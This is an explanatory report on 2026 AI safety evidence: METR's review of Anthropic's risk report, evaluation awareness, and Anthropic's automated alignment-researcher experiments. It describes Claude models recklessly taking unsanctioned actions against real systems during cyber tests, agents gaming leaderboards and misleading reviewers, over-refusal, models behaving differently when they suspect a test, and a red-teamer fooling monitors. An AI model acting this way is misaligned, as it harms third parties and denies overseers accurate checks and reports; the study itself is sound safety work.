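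The objection to a joint project is strongest if oversight has poor returns and nothing can improve them. Li and colleagues prove what follows from poor returns, but their equations include no way for labour to change those returns (λ_S and β_S), even though much of alignment research aims to find better methods. A project could spend its budget looking for a method that helps overseers more than attackers. Its chance of finding one would depend on how spending relates to new knowledge, which both models leave out.

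## METR's review of Anthropic's case that its models are low-risk

In the race equations, oversight capability is a known number, but a real developer has to work out from tests and records how safe its models are. Anthropic published such an assessment in August 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed it. Anthropic is not short of money. A critic's list of its recent actions, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Gaps in its safety case therefore come either from how it chose to use its resources or from things that nobody knows how to do.

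### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model that its staff were already using heavily. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from these models' misalignment as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in summer 2025, and Anthropic still rated it very low in February 2026. The company raised its risk rating because its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

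Part of Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

Another part of the case is about how the models are inclined to behave. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. Its evidence is its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each of these on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them correctly, which is easy to get wrong.

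The remaining evidence is mostly about safeguards, such as monitoring, code review and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). Anthropic thinks these would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. It thinks they are only somewhat likely to work against pervasive misalignment that it has missed.

### Why METR agreed

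Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

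To see why the reason for agreeing matters, write the risk as a product:

risk = P(model is dangerously misaligned) × P(it could cause a catastrophe, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 20%, 2% and 30%. The risk is then 0.12%. If a later model has a 60% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the developer's alignment and monitoring are no better or worse, the risk rises thirtyfold to 3.6%. The earlier risk was low almost entirely because the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe.

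That term is also becoming harder to estimate. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

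METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI systems speeding up AI research. METR had much better access to Anthropic's data for this review. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A joint project building superhuman AI could not argue that its system was too weak to do much harm. It would have to rely on the other two terms, where METR found Anthropic's case less convincing.

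### Shortcomings that more effort could fix

Some of the weaknesses are in work that people already know how to do. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A METR researcher had already spent weeks at Anthropic testing that monitoring by playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out other lapses that the company disclosed, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and direct training on misaligned behaviour in a production run.

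More engineers and better checks could prevent many such lapses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after a Claude agent acted against real people during one of the institute's tests. Several of its teams then tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how they designed the tests. About two months after reporting the incident, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

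METR's access was another fixable problem. The October review was "relatively lightweight", and its three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A joint project without rivals would have less commercial information to protect, although governments might classify much of the same material.

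Effort may not always be enough to make monitoring work. The monitors would have caught METR's researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to fool the monitors. Monitors can often read a model's equivalent of those notes, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. If models stop revealing their plans in readable text, a developer could miss important ones even after hiring many more people to watch the models.

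### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the clearest example of a problem that money alone does not solve. Developers test a model to learn how it will behave elsewhere. If the model can tell tests from real use, it may behave well in general or only when it thinks someone is checking, and developers can't tell which from good test results alone.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in some tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

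Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent test scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. It can then be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such scenarios. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it acts without that suspicion, and those 40 rule out only rates above about 7%. The developer could restore the original precision by running 25,000 scenarios, which a rich company could easily afford. It would still not know whether the 4% of scenarios that raise no suspicion resemble real use. They might be short or dull ones with little opportunity for harm, in which case even a precise estimate from them would not show how often the model misbehaves in real use.

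The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. Considering that it might be in a test is also weaker than believing it, and a careful model might reasonably consider this in real use too. Awareness of a possible test does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. Anthropic's published principles for Claude call for this consistency, while allowing the model to point out that it may be in a test.

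It is hard to establish whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt. An AI investigator examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge then scored how far any awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The score reached the company's threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody can correct the test results for it.

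Developers can sometimes reduce a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, but later models became more aware anyway. METR (2026) had already warned in its March review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that this awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists it among the limitations of its argument.

### A check on the earlier tests

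The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 gave developers a rare chance to compare models' test results with dangerous behaviour in the real world. In four cases, Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such exercises.

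Anthropic published an alignment assessment of these incidents in September and admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. The assessment identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both when it released earlier models, so its tests had found the right faults but badly underestimated how serious they could become.

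The company's first explanation was also too generous. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the most serious incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept acting in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

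Here a model repeatedly described real systems as part of a test, and behaved worse than it should have. This is a different problem from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave better because it suspects a test.

Anthropic also had the resources to search widely for other cases. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. The second covered about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found nothing else as serious. The extra computing power gave the company a much better record of what its models had already done, but was less help in predicting what they would do next.

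To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training contributed to this improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment can't show whether they would mistake a real system for a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the improvement carries over.

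In its defence, Anthropic points out that the models stayed within their assigned exercises. It found no attempts to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals of their own, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. It also says its new blocking monitors reliably catch what happened. However, another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the incident as not real.

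The misconfiguration does not explain the separate incident at UK AISI, which Christiano described in Toronto, because the testers there had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic has since strengthened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set stricter requirements for outside testers, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has also added tests modelled on the incidents, but it expects that its tests still have other gaps. It says that designing evaluations that accurately represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem, and gives this as one of its reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down together.

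## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Some of METR's doubts about Anthropic's models came from questions that nobody knows how to answer yet. OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to find out whether a developer can answer such questions by paying for more research. It planned to run an automated alignment researcher on a vast amount of compute, but the team ended before it could try. In 2026, Anthropic ran two smaller experiments of this kind, in which AI agents proposed training methods, tested them, and used the results to decide what to try next. These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether computing power can produce knowledge about alignment.

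### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic published the first experiment in April. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. If they are right, the field lacks labour more than ideas, and agents should be able to supply that labour.

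The researchers gave the agents the Superalignment team's problem of weak-to-strong supervision and again scored the results by performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 1 means that the weak teacher's mistakes did not reduce the student's performance. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The two models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On this kind of task, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap in 2023.

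To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One method trained the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about, and another trained it to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code. The agents never received the correct answers, but sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training.

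The comparison favored the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own and had the researchers' code to start from. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a person's. It does show that far less than one researcher's annual salary could pay for a very large improvement on this problem.

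Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another, which reached 0.93, used the fact that a model's preference between two answers should not depend on their order. After some ordinary training, the method made many small random changes to the student and moved the student towards those that made its predictions more confident and less dependent on order, both of which can be measured without the correct answers.

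Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and that people needed far less time to understand and verify the solutions than to come up with them themselves. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the field cannot tell real progress from noise, although it comes from a problem with a numerical score.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could use the final test as feedback while still working. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next set. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

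Agents also found ways to get a good score without solving the problem. On math tasks, for example, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones.

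### Trying the methods elsewhere

A method that works on one dataset may depend on peculiarities of that dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' best methods for chat preferences to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

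The hardest test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people found more helpful. The result improved by half a point, which was small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, while the technical report describes it as one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. The method compares each of the teacher's labels with the strong model's own initial preference, estimates how likely the label is to be wrong, and corrects it accordingly. On the production data, Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they failed to bring these preferences out because they asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, without letting it reason first.

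This result matters because developers need methods that work on the models they are about to release. A high PGR on a small open model is useful only if it helps them predict what will work on other models. The earlier table on searching treated results that do not transfer as a sign that knowledge is the limit, because a project could run thousands of successful experiments and still have nothing to use on its next system. The trial shows that success on small models is not enough. But because Anthropic tried only one idea, once, in a fairly crude way, the trial leaves open how often the agents' methods would transfer if researchers tested more of them more carefully.

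A richer developer could also avoid part of the problem by letting agents experiment directly on large models, which takes much more compute. Wen and colleagues point out that ideas found on small models might work less well on large models than ideas found on the large models themselves.

### Ten measurable failures

The second experiment, from August, covers much more of what people usually mean by alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, they chose an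 open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve.

Four agents began by reading the research literature and writing a shared survey of methods. Five others then worked in parallel on the same failure, each repeating a loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and everyone's results so far, searches for more papers, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes a short paper about its choice, which it cannot change after seeing the result.
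3. One monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a more capable model. Another checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The method trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
5. A separate program, whose hidden test data the agent cannot read, scores the trained model and adds the result to a shared leaderboard.

The loop continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

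Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

This resembles PGR, except that the upper limit is a perfect score instead of what the model could achieve with a perfect teacher. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%. If the third benchmark does not improve at all, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not get a good score by improving only the easy benchmarks.

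According to Anthropic's summary of the August experiment, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy.

Another monitor later searched the records for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. The agents' written reasoning usually revealed the cheating, so the same monitor might detect much less of it in models that reveal less of their reasoning.

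### Held-out tests

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It tested the same kind of misbehaviour with different material. On prompt injection, for example, the agents worked with ordinary text tasks, while the hidden benchmark used an AI agent with tools. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements held when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

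They then tested the trained models with Petri, an automated auditing tool that scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The models did better on almost every type of failure. This is the cleanest test because the researchers had not used Petri to choose anything, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

The August methods therefore carried over much better than the April method that Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4. Much of the reason seems to be how people had set up the scoring. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale, with 24 agents working on jailbreaks in three teams, each with its own benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188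 methods in total. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but its average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Extra computing power produced a general improvement only when the agents had to satisfy several different measures.

Even with several measures, further searching may eventually add little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited the winning method and others from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower scores indicate greater safety.

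| Method | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A middling method already gave almost all of the benefit. If this pattern is general, running the agents for longer would improve benchmark scores but add hardly any safety. Four methods per failure are too few to be sure, though, and Chen and colleagues say that the benefit might grow steadily but too slowly for this test to detect. The small models may also have been close to the best behaviour they could learn in half an hour.

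Two much larger runs levelled off as well. In each run, twelve agents with eight H100 chips apiece spent a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in an open model. One model had 32 billion parameters and the other had 72 billion. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. On the larger model, the agents submitted the best method 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later submissions beat it.

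The agents found methods with higher safety scores, but these made the models refuse too many harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best of these had a combined score of 48, while the best method that passed every check had 21.6. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. A developer without rivals might accept some over-refusal, so the limit on safety scores was partly a choice about how useful the models had to be.

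### The check on general ability

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions. They counted damage as clear when the trained model's whole 95% confidence interval fell below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected.

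The winning methods mostly preserved knowledge and mathematical ability, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so every method passed.

The ten results are harder to dismiss together, because every score fell. If training had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The true chance is higher because the runs were not fully independent: they used the same test questions, and some shared a model. Still, a real loss of ability is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. The agents' methods probably carried an alignment tax that the check was too coarse to detect. More spending would help here, because a test with several thousand questions would measure the loss much more precisely.

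### Thirty human ideas

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea as described and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

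The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. But the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from every result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

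Choosing the best of 150 results also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error on each had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The held-out tests suggest that most of the agents' improvement was real, but they do not correct the comparison with people.

The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which figures are compared. In Anthropic's headline comparison, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The first number is for the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead. Both of these methods were based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it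 gives when simply asked. They differed in the details, which an agent can improve by running many experiments.

The agents were much cheaper than the researchers, costing about $4 an hour each, while the researchers were paid $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 does not cover the chips that trained the models, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, a developer with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts from agents than from people.

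### Human direction

After the April experiment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people's only meaningful role in it had been to propose research directions, though people had also chosen the problem and the measure of success. In August, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents still needed human research directions. They started 30 new runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. The two groups did about equally well.

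One more idea from a good researcher did not improve the agents' search. However, all of the agents had already read the same survey of human research, so the experiment did not measure what they could do without human ideas. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at a leading lab, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

People were more useful when the agents had to create the measure of success themselves. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks that would be difficult for AI models but still valid. One was meant to test whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from one sentence of human direction, and 65.9 on the version it built from detailed instructions and source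 material chosen for it. When an agent chose its own topic with no direction, Opus 5 scored 98 on the resulting benchmark, which could therefore reveal almost nothing about what the model couldn't do.

Li and colleagues relied on a single undirected run, and they expect agents to need less help as models improve. But their result fits both of Anthropic's experiments, in which agents searched very effectively once people had decided what to measure. Wen and colleagues similarly wrote in April that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

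### Does variety help?

A project with a large budget could run thousands of agents, but it would gain little from most of them if they all had the same idea. The two experiments provide conflicting evidence about how serious this problem is.

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team started with a different vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal activity or giving some training examples more weight than others. Agents on the second team got no suggestions and soon settled on a few similar approaches. That team made much slower progress, although it still reached almost three times the human baseline. Too much guidance also hurt performance. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance.

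In August, the agents' scores kept rising while the range of their ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly. They concentrated on methods already prominent in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% involved training it on pairs of better and worse responses.

Chen and colleagues also tried to create variety. For jailbreaks, they compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one, and teams whose agents each had a different one, with seven runs of each. They measured variety on a scale from 0, when every recent method belongs to the same family, to 3, when the methods are spread evenly over eight families. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three types of team ended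 near 0.4 with similar scores.

The August result rests on more evidence, since the April comparison used only one team of each type. But both results could be right, because the problems were different. In April the best existing method recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that stayed close to the literature probably wouldn't have found a good solution. In August the literature already contained approaches that worked, and agents could do well by refining them. If this explanation is correct, variety will matter most on problems where existing methods fail, and aligning superhuman AI is probably one of them.

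Another test suggests that the August agents also missed some good ideas. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues let the agents test a method only if an AI judge considered it surprising enough, a requirement that takes little extra compute. The winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier winners. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was less safe.

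### Claude Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8

All the models in the main August experiment were much weaker than the agents that trained them. A developer of superhuman AI would face the opposite situation, so Chen and colleagues ran a small trial in which a weaker agent, Claude Sonnet 5, trained a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This early version had been through some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on a general index of AI capabilities, and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

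The agent could create training examples but could not change the training method. It had to improve on all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of them, refused more harmless requests, or showed more awareness that it might be in a test. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best reached an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets.

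This is a better result than the April attempt on Sonnet 4, and it supports letting agents work directly on the model that matters. It also adds to the evidence that small amounts of data can greatly improve the behaviour of current models. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues more modestly compare it with published training recipes for open models, which used about 100 to 600 times as many examples.

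There are three reasons to be careful about the 65%. The agent optimised its solutions against the Petri audit, so the final score comes from the same kind of test it was trying to pass. The score is also the highest from more than 50 solutions. Finally, the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning that models go through for other tasks.

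The two models were also only two points apart on the index, a much smaller gap than the one between people and a superhuman system. Both came from the same company and probably learned from much of the same material. The trial shows that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one when an audit measures the result. Nested oversight would require a chain of such steps, each with an audit that still detects misbehaviour in the stronger model.

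### New methods or faster tuning?

The agents produced some new methods, but their work in August was mostly combining and tuning known ones, much faster than people could. On a scale from 1 to 100, AI judges rated the originality of the winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Scores around 40 mean roughly an obvious combination of known techniques, or a small step beyond one.

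Combining known techniques can produce useful knowledge. The best method for reducing sycophancy adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less eager to agree, collected its answers in that state, and trained the ordinary model to match them. Researchers had already published both techniques. When Chen and colleagues allowed the agents only standard training on example answers, the best result closed 6.0% of the gap with unaltered public datasets and 4.5% when the agents could build the examples however they liked. The second figure rose to 18.7% when the agents could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they could use every kind of training. The agents found which combination worked for this model and roughly how much each part contributed, which nobody had known before.

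The April methods were more inventive. Wen and colleagues call one of them "alien" because it chose training examples by how well the teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal organisation of the data. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Their agents had more reason to try unfamiliar methods, since the known ones did so badly.

These results suggest that c in the earlier formula, the knowledge gained per unit of spending, is well above zero for problems where a score measures progress well. This contradicts the view that extra resources would yield only noise. It also weakens one argument for a joint project, because any leading company can afford such experiments while racing. A joint project would have a clearer advantage in testing its largest models, which takes far more compute.

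Nobody knows what c is for problems without a good score. An earlier title of the August paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered alignment failures in general. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. People had already noticed, described and built tests for the ten failures in the paper. An agent has nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark.

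These two experiments don't cover every problem that can be scored, however. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists several areas where researchers can already measure progress, including scalable oversight and control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. In other areas, he thinks people could write down criteria, let agents optimise for them, and revise the criteria until cheating was hard enough. Anthropic also hopes that better methods for weak-to-strong supervision could help train agents to judge research that has no simple score. Those methods would have to work well outside the tasks on which the agents found them, and the one Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 did not.

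## The UK AI Security Institute's warning about automated alignment research

Chen and colleagues warned that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In support, they cited *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had published three months earlier. In it, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer that hands alignment research to AI agents could become wrongly convinced that its next model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research and people review the results.

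### The plan and how it could fail

In the plan they examine, AI agents and people work together on aligning the next generation of agents. The research ends in an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new generation is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, and they join the research on the generation after them. People hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that if each increase in capability is small, each generation will be able to solve the problems the next one presents.

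The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation, though in that case the developer would know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and concentrate on research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed. A joint project could stop if its members knew they had no solution, but these errors could convince them that they had one. They would then go ahead, and a bigger budget might only give them more studies to cite in support.

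### The argument

The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. An assessor is calibrated if about 99 in 100 of the models it rates 99% likely to be safe really are safe. Most of the difficulty is in calibration, because a low risk estimate is easy to produce if it doesn't have to be trustworthy.

The argument concerns what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which lack the clear criteria of success found in crisp tasks such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Competent experts may disagree about the result of a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can do even if they can't say exactly how. The argument is about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that reviewers tend to make the same mistakes and adding more reviewers does not cancel them out.

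One such task is deciding what a measurement means. Developers can't give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, small, deliberately misaligned models, and probes of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much to infer about the real system from these substitutes. Two other such tasks are combining many uncertain results into one probability and choosing which lines of research deserve more resources. Capabilities research has less of this trouble, because developers can usually train a model and check whether its benchmark score went up.

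Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on people's approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can read the name. Agents that share weights, training processes and data tend to be wrong about the same things. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between studies become hard to trace. Finally, a solution for superhuman AI may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

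Training could reduce or increase the number of errors that survive review, depending on whether it also teaches the agent to make subtler ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Nineteen errors then survive review. If training cuts the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, only 10 survive. The research has improved, although reviewers now catch half of the errors instead of five in six. But if training also teaches the agent to make less visible errors, and the number of subtle ones rises to 30, then 28 errors survive, more than before training. Bowkis and colleagues think errors could become harder to spot in this way, but they haven't measured this.

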